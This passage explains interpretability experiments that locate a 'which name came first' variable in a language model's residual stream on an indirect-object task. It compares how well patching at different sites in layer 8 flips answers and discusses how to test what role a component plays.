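They first checked whether the effect in the residual stream depended on a part that later computation does not use. When they removed whatever the queries of the three name mover heads could not read, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They then looked for the variable without training, by calculating which change in the residual stream would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. The cosine similarity between this direction and the one trained to change the answer was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions, so the name movers, which should use the signal, are sensitive to the trained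 direction. They also confirmed that the S-inhibition heads, which should produce the signal, write to that direction in ordinary runs.

The site also helped. Everything that earlier layers contribute at the last token passes through the residual stream, so no signal from them can get around the patch at that position. A signal can bypass an MLP. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions at bottlenecks like the residual stream.

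Whether a finer site helps also depends on what the researcher leaves out. Wu and colleagues trained directions on successively smaller parts of layer 8 and measured how many answers each could flip:

| Part of layer 8 in which the search took place | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Residual stream after the layer | about 69% |
| Output of the attention layer | about 48% |
| Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together | under 20% |
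| Any single head | 0% |

Restricting the residual stream patch to one direction out of 768 made it more effective, but patching one head out of twelve flipped no answers. The effect is spread across the heads, and none of them shifts the logits enough on its own. Flipped answers are a strict measure, so a head may still contribute without flipping any. But the results show that a single head is too small a unit for the variable "which name came first", even though one direction is enough to represent it.

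A finer variable should also predict something that the coarse one does not. Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what role it plays. To show its role, they ask researchers to state in advance which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. They give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing properly when one brain region is suddenly silenced but recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits, so its effect doesn't measure what the region itself contributes to song.

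For the position direction, the prediction is that patching it should move the name movers' attention from one place in the sentence to the other, whatever names stand there, and leave the values at those places unchanged. If the source sentence contains two different names, the model should still answer with a name from the receiving sentence. Patching the whole residual stream might not give this result, because it may also carry over information about the names themselves. A control network with random weights at the site should fail these tests. If it passes, the test results depend on where the site lies rather than on what the network has learned there.
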